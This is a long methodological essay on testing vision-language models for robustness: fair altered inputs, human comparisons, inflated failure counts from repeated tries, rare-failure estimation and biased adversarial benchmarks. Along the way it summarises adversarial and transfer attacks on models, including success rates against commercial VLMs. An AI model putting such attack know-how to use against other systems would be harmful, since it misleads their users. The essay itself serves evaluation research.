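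When images are blurred, noisy or resized, training a model to reason often raises its accuracy but does not reliably reduce how much accuracy it loses from these changes. Extra reasoning at test time does not seem to reduce the loss either, judging by the Qwen models that were told to work step by step. Developers who want a model to cope with poor images therefore probably need to improve its perception, for example by training it on resized and distorted images. The robot results are too mixed to show whether either kind of reasoning protects a VLM against gradient attacks.

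## When an altered image or question is a fair test

A wrong answer to an altered item counts against a model only if the tester knows the correct answer, has made only the kinds of change the test allows, and has checked that the altered image shows what it is supposed to show. To claim that people would have done better, the tester must also give people the same test.

### Knowing the correct answer

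Rerunning CLEVR's question program on each new scene, as Mouselinos and colleagues did, is the most reliable check. But the program does not use the image, so its answer could depend on something barely visible. CLEVR's placement rules reduce this risk. Objects must be at least 0.4 units apart along the main directions, on a floor that runs from −3 to 3, so that relations such as "left of" stay clear. Mouselinos and colleagues define a visually fair scene as one in which no object hides another, but the rules require only 200 visible pixels per object, a patch of about 14 by 14, so they still allow a good deal of overlap.

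Most images have no scene graph, so people have to check them. Sun and colleagues did this for Distract-Bench, which adds true but irrelevant details, and ended up with 506 items from 800 source questions. When many items are faulty, even careful reviewers will probably miss some. If all 294 missing items were faulty and the reviewers caught 95% of the faulty ones, about 15 would remain, or 3% of the benchmark. The constant-function question described earlier seems to be one of them. A few such items matter little for a model that lost 11 points, but they could account for much of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1.2-point loss, which is only about six questions.

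Another model can check many more items than people can, but it may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. Qi and Wang used three VLMs as a filter, which removed nearly all the wrong labels in their sample but also a third of the genuine errors.

### Changes that alter the correct answer

A tester may also assume that a change preserves the answer when it does not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of error that a model can make after answering the original image correctly:

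| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same | Correct | Sensitivity error |
| Correct answer changes | Invariance error | Correct if it gives the new answer |

For the bottom row, a test that keeps the original answer key marks an invariance error as correct and a correct response to the change as wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that this can happen even when a mathematical proof guarantees a model's robustness. They used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, their program searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then made the test image more like that one, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand within the same limit.

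Forty people labelled samples of the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones. The researchers then tested a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it counts the original label as correct even when people now see a different digit.

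Training for robustness made models more likely to misclassify images altered to show a different digit. When people saw a new digit in an automatically altered image, an ordinary model agreed with them 51% of the time, while one of the models designed to resist small changes agreed 8% of the time.

A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255, and MNIST's digits are very simple, so these rates do not carry over to photographs. But a small limit does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Within 8/255, a search could erase pale text that differs from its background by up to 16 of the 255 steps, which would matter for a question about the text. Tramèr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. Many of the transfer attacks on closed VLMs use a limit of 16/255.

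A better measure of distance would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a measure always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. Anyone could then classify a new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled image. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the recognition task. It would be harder still for VQA, because the same change to an image can alter the correct answer to one question but not another.

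A test is fairer if it includes some changes that alter the correct answer. The CLEVR game discards such changes, so a model that gave the same answer to a question whatever the scene showed would appear perfectly robust. The game could have scored those scenes too, since the question program calculates their new answers. The tests with five-legged animals show that VLMs do make invariance errors, in which a model's answer stays the same when it should change.

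### Staying within the allowed changes

CLEVR's placement rules also stopped the adversary from stretching scenes until everything looked small. In stretched scenes, one model mistook a large brown cylinder for a small one, and another mistook a blue cube for a sphere.

The mistake about size is partly a matter of convention. CLEVR's small objects are about 40% as big as its large ones, so a large object far away can look like a small one nearby. Mistaking a cube for a sphere is clearly wrong, but it suggests that the model had trouble recognizing a tiny object rather than reasoning about it. It therefore made sense to exclude both mistakes from a test of reasoning.

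The case for counting unusual inputs is stronger when people will use the system. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a self-driving car must cope with stop signs that have blown over and pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. A failure on an unusual input is therefore a real failure, even though few training sets will include many such pictures. It does not show that the model fails on ordinary inputs, and testers can report results on the two kinds of input separately.

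Testers should also decide which changes to allow before the search begins. Otherwise, a developer can dismiss any failure as unrealistic, and a critic can keep loosening the rules until the model fails. Even with fixed rules, an allowed scene may be far from typical. For example, the CLEVR adversary found arrangements that random search almost never did.

### Failures caused by rendering or editing

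A model may fail on an altered picture because the software drew it badly. One way to check is to redraw the picture with the same software but without the change being tested, as Jiang and colleagues did when they redrew charts with their original data. The random CLEVR rearrangements are a similar check. They used the same renderer as the adversary's scenes and caused almost no errors, so rendering alone is unlikely to explain the adversary's success.

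Sorokin and Friedl checked ISU-Test's rendered car interiors more directly by recreating 53 scenes in a real car, with three people as drivers and a doll as the baby. Recreating the scenes took up to six hours. They chose the scenes at random from those that the light version of BMW's prototype had passed or failed. Three annotators judged by majority vote that every photograph showed the same situation as its rendered counterpart. The researchers then gave each image to the prototype three times and took its most common answer for each of 12 features, such as the seat belt and the suitcase.

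The prototype was either right on both images or wrong on both for 89% of the features. Sorokin and Friedl call this the validity rate, but it does not show that 89% of the failures also occur in a real car. The rate covers passing scenes as well as failing ones, and the prototype may still get most features right in a failing scene. If it were right about 94% of the features in each set of images, and its errors on the two sets were unrelated, the agreement would still be about 89%. A more useful figure would be the share of mistakes on rendered images that the prototype repeated on the photographs.

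Results for the two sets of images differed only 2% of the time on driver-related features such as expression, gender and whether there was a phone. They differed more often for luggage in the back and for a belt worn over a black shirt. Sorokin and Friedl suggest that the rendered black belt was hard to see against the shirt. If so, some of the seat-belt failures may come from the rendering. The check covered only one system, so it does not show whether GPT-5-Chat would still describe happy drivers as serious if their faces were real.

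The researchers made the rendered images look more like photographs by transferring the visual style of one real scene to them, which raised agreement slightly, by 2.6%. They also tried general image-editing models, but these sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera angle. Such edits can change the correct answer, so a more realistic image may be a less valid test.

### Giving people the same test

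Mouselinos and colleagues ran a small human study to check that the adversary's scenes were not simply hard. Participants saw 20 questions, each with a picture of the scene before and after a rearrangement, and reported whether the answer had changed. In half of the questions, the rearrangement had fooled a model but left the correct answer the same, and participants recognised 91% of these as unchanged. In the other half, the correct answer had changed, and participants noticed this 95% of the time.

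This suggests that the rearranged scenes were still readable, but it is weak evidence that people are more robust than the models. The paper does not give the number of participants, and only ten items tested the changes that had fooled models. Participants could also get an item right without knowing the answer to its question, for example by noticing that the relevant objects had kept their relative positions, or by miscounting the objects the same way in both pictures.

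The way the items were chosen also favoured people. The search picked these ten scenes because a model failed on them, but nobody had searched for scenes that confuse people. A more even comparison would search for both kinds of scene, or use scenes chosen without looking at answers from either people or models.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to mislead ten image classifiers, for example into labelling a cat as a dog. They changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, enough for people to notice. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by patterns that interrupted further visual processing, and asked them to choose between two labels.

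People made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals. They also made more than on control images, to which the researchers had added the same pixel changes flipped upside down, so noise alone does not explain the extra mistakes. In another test, neither label was correct, but people still chose the one the change was meant to suggest more often than chance.

The altered images affected people much less than they affected models. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data and estimates that the images raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. Elsayed and colleagues' images succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two classifiers that they had not used in the search.

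Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, altered in different ways by between 2/255 and 16/255, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants chose the version that the classifiers favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, on average. Preferring one version does not mean that a person would misidentify the object, for example by calling an elephant a clock. In two of the experiments, the photograph showed something else entirely, so neither choice was correct.

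These studies don't establish how robust people are. The adversary could calculate the classifiers' gradients but not those of a human brain, so people faced only attacks transferred from models. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time may be more robust, or may be vulnerable to other changes that nobody knows how to find. Human mistakes are also hard to define. If most people with unlimited time give an altered image a new label, a test that relies on human labels would score that label as correct.

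### Performance and competence

People and models may face different obstacles even when they receive the same images. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes a distinction that cognitive scientists use when studying people and applies it to machines. Competence is the knowledge or ability a system has, while performance is what it does in a particular situation. Someone who can add may still get a sum wrong in a noisy room. Likewise, a model may have an ability but fail a test of it because of a superficial constraint.

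Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which can mean giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues did the first two by blurring the classifiers' input, to imitate the way human vision loses detail away from the centre, and by giving people very little time. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues found that a previously reported difference in object recognition disappeared when the conditions were more equal. Some differences are easy to overlook, such as the fact that people, unlike algorithms, get tired during a long test, which *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out.

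Earlier results suggest that the distinction applies to VLMs. GPT-4o had more information about pairs of similar photographs than its ordinary answers showed. The vision encoders that Vo and colleagues examined detected extra legs, but the complete models usually miscounted the legs.

One objection to distinguishing a model's competence from its performance is that users depend on performance. If a car's VLM misses an unfastened seat belt, the passenger is no safer because its vision encoder detected it. The distinction is more useful for deciding what to fix and for judging claims that a model cannot reason at all. A defender of the model could also blame any failure on a hidden constraint. That explanation becomes testable if the defender names the constraint and someone removes it. If the model still fails, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

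Testers can also overestimate people when comparing them with models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. CLEVR's human baseline, for example, uses majority votes, so a typical person working alone may well do worse. Testers who do not measure human accuracy on the altered items may assume it would be 100%.

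Some experiments suggest that pixel attacks exploit patterns that people cannot interpret but that help to predict the labels of new images. In a 2020 article on artefacts in deep learning, Buckner suggests that such a pattern might be a useful property of the world that people miss, or an artefact of how neural networks process images. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of these artefacts to decide which patterns a network should use and which it should ignore.

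The experiments on people give some evidence that the patterns are more than quirks of one network. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate how a machine would label images designed to fool it, including some that looked like television static. Veerabadran and colleagues note that Dujmović and others consider this agreement weak and dependent on the choice of images and the design of the experiment.

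A pattern can predict labels in a dataset without having much to do with the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image, which is a fairly good predictor of whether the digit is an 8 but would probably be a poor one for handwriting in general. For most questions about images, we can judge the answer without a theory of artefacts. When OpenFlamingo described a line of elephants as a kitten, it was wrong because the picture showed elephants, even if a predictive pattern might have explained the mistake.

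### Matching the changes to a real setting

Whether a change is fair also depends on what the test is for. Gilmer and colleagues looked for realistic situations that matched the restrictions researchers place on an attacker:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | No compelling example found |
| A given image, changed in any way that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must evade a copyright filter |
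| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that must fool a face recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Any input with the required content | An advertisement in a spam email |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Many papers have justified research on tiny pixel changes on security grounds. Gilmer and colleagues reply that real attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker who can choose the image could also keep submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong, which is easier if a defence has lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

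Robustness to small changes may also offer little protection against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST model that had withstood many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background around each digit. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries. In both cases, people could still easily read the digits.

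VLMs have created new uses for subtle image changes, such as Schlarmann and Hein's example of a published image that misleads other people's models. The users of those models have never seen the original, so the change can be visible as long as the image looks genuine. People who alter their own photographs to keep them out of AI training have a better reason to want a very small change, but they could probably accept a slightly visible one.

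Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought that ordinary test sets do not necessarily reflect the conditions a model will face either, and that an error matters more if attackers can find and repeat it easily. In his view, developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. If this share is p, then

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary images + p × accuracy under attack.

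When Malik and colleagues gave a LLaVA model a more robust vision encoder, the model scored 2.6 points lower on ordinary images and 25.9 points higher on attacked ones. If all errors are equally serious, the more robust model is the better choice only when more than about 9% of its images are attacked this way. A public service that screens uploaded images might reach that level, but a model that reads charts for a company's own staff almost certainly would not.

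The calculation applies only when there is an attacker. ISU-Test has none, so its fairness depends on whether its scenes could occur in a real car. Sorokin and Friedl confirmed their choice of features with experts from BMW. The CLEVR game, which does not represent any practical setting, tests a claim about reasoning, so its rules have to exclude failures with causes other than faulty reasoning.

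## What found failures say about failure rates and model rankings

Researchers use searches for errors to support three claims that need different evidence. To show that a failure exists, a tester needs one allowed input that the model reliably gets wrong. A successful search directly supports only this claim. To show that failures are common in ordinary use, the tester needs a sample of the inputs that users submit. To show that model A is more robust than model B, the tester has to give both models the same inputs or search both equally hard, with enough items to rule out chance.

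### Failures produced by repeated tries

Suppose a model has an independent 2% chance of error on every answer, and an adversary can try 50 versions of each item. The adversary would appear to break 64% of the items (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), although no item is harder than any other. The table shows how this share depends on the number of versions tried, for this model and for one that makes half as many errors.

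| Tries per item | Items broken, 1% error rate | Items broken, 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The better model tested with 100 tries looks almost the same as the worse model tested with 50. With 500 tries, nearly every item breaks for both models, so the difference between them disappears. The share of broken items therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of tries.

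Real searches show the same effect. *VLTest* looks for pairs of changes, one to the image and one to the question, that a model handles separately but not together. With a budget of 1,000 calls per item for these combinations, it found one failure per 7.6 calls on average, and at least one on 98.2% of the items. The 98.2% figure makes the models sound far more fragile, although both figures describe the same experiment.

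Repeated tries can also make a failure look more consistent than it is. Suppose an adversary runs each of 50 versions four times and keeps the one with the most errors. If the model has a 20% chance of error on every version, it has a 75% chance of making three or four errors in four runs on at least one of them. The adversary would then report an error rate of at least 75% on that version, although the model's true error rate is 20%.

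### Retesting and equal budgets

The simplest remedy is to run each found failure again and count only the new answers. In the example with a 2% error rate, the search would find about 636 failures from 1,000 items. If the errors come from randomness in the model's answers, only about 2% of those failures, or about 13, would recur on a fresh run.

*VLTest* reruns the original item and each altered version five more times on two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counts an answer as wrong if at least three of the five new answers are wrong. This rule would count an input with a true error rate of 2% as wrong less than once in 10,000 times, and one with a true error rate of 90% as wrong 99% of the time. The models' answers varied on between 2.3% and 4.7% of the original items, which is only one or two items in each test.

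Retesting does not help if the errors are fixed but scattered. A model might always fail on the same 2% of each item's versions. Fifty tries would again break about 64% of the items, and every failure would recur on retesting. These failures are real, but they do not show that the broken items are unusually hard or that the search worked better than chance. To find out, the tester needs to run a random search with the same budget, starting items, allowed changes and judge.

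*JevAdvBench* (2026), which attacks models that make decisions from text, shows why the budgets must match. A single proposed change altered 13.1% of the decisions, while the full search altered 43.2%. The paper credits the gain to the combination of a larger budget, choice among candidates and feedback from the model. But four independent tries, each with a 13.1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 43% of the time (1 − 0.869⁴). Real tries on the same question are not independent, so this calculation does not show that feedback was useless, but comparing the full search with a single try cannot show how much feedback helped.

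The baselines in *VLTest* separate these effects better because they all had the same budget. Randomly pairing image changes with question changes found an average of 70 joint failures per 1,000 calls. Filtering out changes that probably altered the correct answer raised this to 119, still with random pairing. The complete method, which also uses the model's earlier answers to choose which pairs to try first, found 142. About two thirds of the improvement over unfiltered random pairing therefore came from better candidates rather than feedback.

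A random baseline can also show that a model fails so often that no search is needed to find failures. *FATE-VLA* (2026) compared six ways of generating test scenes for models that control robots. On OpenVLA-7b, all six, including random generation, produced failures between 95.3% and 97.5% of the time. The same was true of MoonDream2 in the ISU-Test experiments.

An equal budget should include every call that the search makes to the tested model. *VLTest*, for example, counts the calls that rival methods use to score possible changes as well as those that produce a final test. A fair comparison involving a trained questioner would also report the calls made during its training. Otherwise a method could look efficient because it did most of its searching before the count began.

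### Estimating how often a model fails

A search for failures concentrates on inputs that are likely to fail, so the share of its tries that succeed is not the model's failure rate in use. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searched a library of 12,016 inputs for ones that produced an error score above a chosen threshold in world models, which predict how an environment will change. With 64 tries per run, random search found such an input in 10.9% of runs, a standard guided search in 40.6%, and the paper's own method in 54.7%. The paper notes that the random search's success rate does not estimate how common failures are in deployment.

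If each try was a uniform random draw from the library, the random search's 10.9% chance of success in 64 tries means that about 0.18% of the library's inputs, or roughly 22, exceed the threshold. This calculation does not work for the guided searches, because their chance of choosing each input depended on earlier results. The 0.18% would estimate the failure rate in deployment only if users' inputs resembled a random draw from the library.

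Dependence between tries is a problem even when a search uses no feedback. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models searches that make each new input by altering the last one. The share of failures along such a search can take a long time to settle, because the search may stay near its starting point. A thousand successive alterations of one photograph can therefore be much less informative than a thousand separate photographs.

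To estimate a deployment failure rate, the tester has to specify a distribution of inputs. For a VQA system, the tester might sample randomly from the questions that users asked last month, with their images. If the tester checks n independent questions and finds k errors, the estimated failure rate is k/n. With ISU-Test's random scenes, the tester would also have to make the scenes match real conditions, since real drivers do not hold phones or carry suitcases as often as drivers in the generated scenes.

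For very rare failures, ordinary sampling takes too many tries. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a method called adaptive multi-level splitting. It requires a score s(x) that rises as the model gets closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. For an image classifier, s(x) can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The quantity to estimate is

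failure probability = P(s(X) ≥ 0), with X drawn from the stated distribution.

The method reaches the rare failures through a series of less rare events:

1. Draw a large number of inputs from the distribution and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that the highest-scoring 10% of the inputs reach.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the remaining ones at random until there are as many as before.
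4. Change each copy slightly, many times, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. The rule for accepting changes keeps the copies distributed like draws from the original distribution that happen to score above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that reached each level.

If 10% of the inputs in each group reach the next level, for six levels, and 30% of the last group are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. The method uses the score to move towards failures and, unlike an ordinary search, also estimates how unlikely they are.

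Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An earlier study had specified 500 properties that the network should have, and exact methods had shown that 172 of them could fail. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion draws found no failure for 8 of the 172. Splitting found failures for all of them, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary sampling. Splitting also agreed with ordinary sampling on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where failures were common enough to compare the two methods.

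The method would be expensive for a commercial VLM. In the car experiment, it used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 changes to each, or up to 10 million model calls per level. It also needs a score rather than just right or wrong answers, and closed models often don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate one. For such models, sampling ordinary questions and reporting an upper limit on the failure rate may be more practical. If 3,000 random questions produce no failures, the rate is probably below 0.1%.

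A low failure probability is also little reassurance if someone is trying to cause failures. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are when there is an effective adversary. The pixel changes that gradient searches find are an extreme case.

### Test sets made from one model's failures

Researchers often collect the failures found with one model and use them to test others. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 50 of these errors are on the same questions. Model C gets 200 wrong, and its errors are unrelated to A's. A tester then makes a new test from the 100 questions that A got wrong:

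| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Accuracy on A's 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 80% |

C ranks first on the new test even though it makes twice as many errors as the other models. The test measures how much each model's errors overlap with A's, not how many errors it makes.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect using 18 models and four language datasets. Two datasets test whether one sentence follows from another, and two contain commonsense questions. With each model in turn as the adversary, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text, removed the test items these classifiers usually got right, and tested all 18 models on the rest.

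Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Some of this change was probably noise, because scores on the hardest sets were close together and only slightly above chance, so a few answers could change a model's rank.

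When the tested model and the adversary started from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose, even though the researchers had trained the two separately for the task. Noise does not explain this pattern. On AdVQA's human-written questions, the attacked model similarly scored 16 points below a copy trained from another random seed.

The filtering also favoured items on which human annotators disagreed. Five people had labelled each item in the two sentence datasets, and they agreed less on the items left by stronger adversaries. These items may be ambiguous or mislabelled as well as difficult. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries to reduce the disadvantage to any one model, but point out that this would not solve the problem of disputed labels, which occurred with every adversary.

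### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

In 2021, researchers in language processing disagreed about whether to replace ordinary test sets with collections of model failures. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accepted that existing benchmarks were too easy and often flawed, but argued against this remedy. They pointed out that a model can do well on such a test by making different errors from the adversary, as model C does above. A developer could even arrange this deliberately, for instance by avoiding the adversary's training data.

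Their other main objection is that a test that excludes everything the adversary could already do cannot show whether a newer model has lost one of those abilities. They add in a footnote that anyone could make an unreasonable test for any imperfect model by including only the items it gets wrong. Low scores on adversarial tests therefore partly reflect how researchers choose the items.

Bowman and Dahl preferred larger and harder ordinary test sets with more careful labels. This is expensive, because small differences between accurate models take many items to detect. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. By the standard-error formula, distinguishing 98.1% from 98% takes about 12 times as many items as distinguishing 81% from 80%. (They put it at about 100 times.)

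*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform on which people write questions to fool current models, and responds to several of these concerns. It argues that the worst case matters more than the average when people rely on a system in critical settings. It recommends using several models with different designs as adversaries, so that a test doesn't depend too heavily on one model. It also recommends combining adversarial questions with natural ones and continuing to test models on earlier rounds to detect lost abilities.

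They concede that they cannot account for models that do not exist yet, but hope that a varied group of good current models will be a reasonable substitute. They also report that results on ANLI, an adversarial language test, did not differ dramatically between models. But Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at about chance on the test's later rounds, while RoBERTa-Large, the model that people had tried to fool, scored markedly below chance.

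Later research on training data partly supports the Dynabench approach. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compared ways of collecting training examples over 20 rounds. Ordinary examples improved models faster at first, but adversarial ones produced better models in the end, especially when the researchers updated the adversary after each round. This is evidence that found failures are useful for training, but it does not address the objection that they make a biased test.

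In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analyse an idealised process in which people find all of a model's errors, add them to the data and train the next model. Suppose each model has an error rate of at most ε on the data it learns from. If the starting data resembles the inputs that matter, a majority vote of the first three models has an error rate of order ε². For ε = 5%, that is a constant times 0.25%. They prove that further rounds may bring no more improvement, because later models can get wrong what earlier ones got right.

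This result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with steady progress over 20 rounds on a particular task. The model assumes correct labels. Shirali and colleagues show that when some labels are wrong, the benchmark increasingly concentrates on the mislabelled items, much as Phang and colleagues' filters favoured disputed ones.

### Searching afresh or sharing the failures

Bowman and Dahl saw a place for adversarial competitions, in which testers search for each model's failures separately and compare how hard they are to find. The comparison measures how well each model withstands a particular search with a particular budget. No model has to answer questions chosen to exploit another's weaknesses, and testers can add new models later on the same terms.

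A fresh search for failures can still compare models unfairly if it works better on some models for reasons unrelated to robustness. One transfer attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 9% of the time and another 70%, so a competition that used only the weaker attack would have overstated the model's robustness. The starting items can also differ between models. *VLTest* starts only from items that a model answers correctly, which made up 61% to 84% of those sampled across its main tests. A more accurate model therefore starts with some harder items, on which it may be closer to failing.

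With this procedure, Qwen3-VL-32B had 20% to 29% fewer joint failures per 1,000 calls than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, depending on the task. The larger model may well be more robust, but *VLTest* warns against ranking models by its failure rates, partly because those rates depend on how often the judge rejects apparent failures. Testers could make the comparison fairer by starting only from items that both models answer correctly.

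Testing models on a shared set of found failures takes less effort, but it measures how many weaknesses they share with the model used to find those failures. This is unfair to that model and models related to it, and it can miss weaknesses that only the other models have. Using several models to choose the items spreads the disadvantage among them.

Testers can also combine the two designs. They search both models with the same budget, then give each model the failures found with the other. Suppose A gets 30% of B's failures wrong, while B gets 60% of A's failures wrong. The errors they share are the same in both cases, so

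A's error rate × 60% = B's error rate × 30%,

and A makes half as many errors as B. This holds only if the found failures are representative of all the failures in the space searched. A search that keeps finding one kind of failure would not meet this condition, but random search would.

### Rankings that change with the markers

A ranking can be fragile even when nobody has searched for failures. In an early example from language processing, *How Robust are Model Rankings* (Mishra and Arunkumar, 2021) gave harder test items more weight. Weighting by three different measures of difficulty changed the positions of six, eight and nine of the ten models, respectively. People can reasonably disagree about how much difficult items should count, but on some VLM benchmarks even the colour of a marker affects the ranking.

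*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine VLMs on two tasks that use points marked on an image. In one, the model picks which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In the other, it finds the point in a second image that corresponds to a marked point in the first, such as the same part of an object. The tests used a default marker, a small red circle with a label above it, and 16 alternatives that varied its colour, shape, size or label.

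Changing the markers sometimes reversed the ranking of two models. On the depth task, Llama 4 Scout scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers but lower with blue ones. On the matching task, smaller label text lowered the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout and InternVL3-8B by more than 10 points each, and moved Llama from third place to sixth. No marker style was best for every model, so the changes did not simply make the task easier or harder for all of them.

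To show that someone could manipulate a leaderboard, Feng and colleagues chose marker styles and a sample of questions from BLINK, an existing benchmark, that helped or hurt InternVL3-8B:

| Markers | InternVL3-8B | Rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.47% | 4 | 77.65% | 2 |
| Square markers | 63.53% | 8 | 84.71% | 2 |
| Larger label text | 77.65% | 3 | 76.47% | 5 |

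The percentages are consistent with a test of 85 questions. If so, InternVL3-8B overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro because it got one more question right and Gemini got one fewer. With the default markers, only six correct answers separated second place from eighth. The drop with square markers was larger, at 11 questions, but the researchers had picked that case from many combinations, and choosing the style that raises or lowers a score the most is itself a search with repeated tries.

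Feng and colleagues therefore built VPBench, a much larger set of about 35,000 marked images across all the styles. Every model had at least one style on which its accuracy differed significantly from the default. But with 16 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, a model would have a 56% chance of at least one such result by luck. This finding is therefore weaker evidence that marker style matters than the drops of more than 10 points on the matching task.

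They also drew 1,000 random samples of 100 questions each from the larger set. The rankings varied widely between samples, although the models and markers stayed the same. Differences in JPEG compression too slight for most people to notice also changed the rankings on BLINK's depth task. On MME, a more conventional VLM benchmark, compression swapped the ranks of only one pair of models, and accuracy varied less between random samples.

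They advise averaging results over several marker styles, publishing the unmarked images with the coordinates of the points, and treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap substantially. Comparing two models directly on the same questions can be more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because both models get the same easy and hard questions.

### What a robustness report should state

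- The starting items and how the testers chose them, including whether they kept only those the model answered correctly.
- The changes that the search was allowed to make.
- How the testers determined the correct answers, and how often people disagreed with the judge.
- The number of tries per item and the total number of calls to the tested model, including unsuccessful tries and any calls made to train the search.
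- The results of random search with the same budget, filters and judge.
- How many found failures recurred on fresh runs, and how many runs the testers used.
- The models that guided the search or helped to select the items, and any tested models that share their pretrained parts.
- The distribution of inputs behind any claimed failure rate, with a confidence interval.
- For rankings, the difference between models on the same items, its uncertainty, and whether the order holds across versions of the test.
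- The model versions, reasoning settings and image processing, including size and compression.
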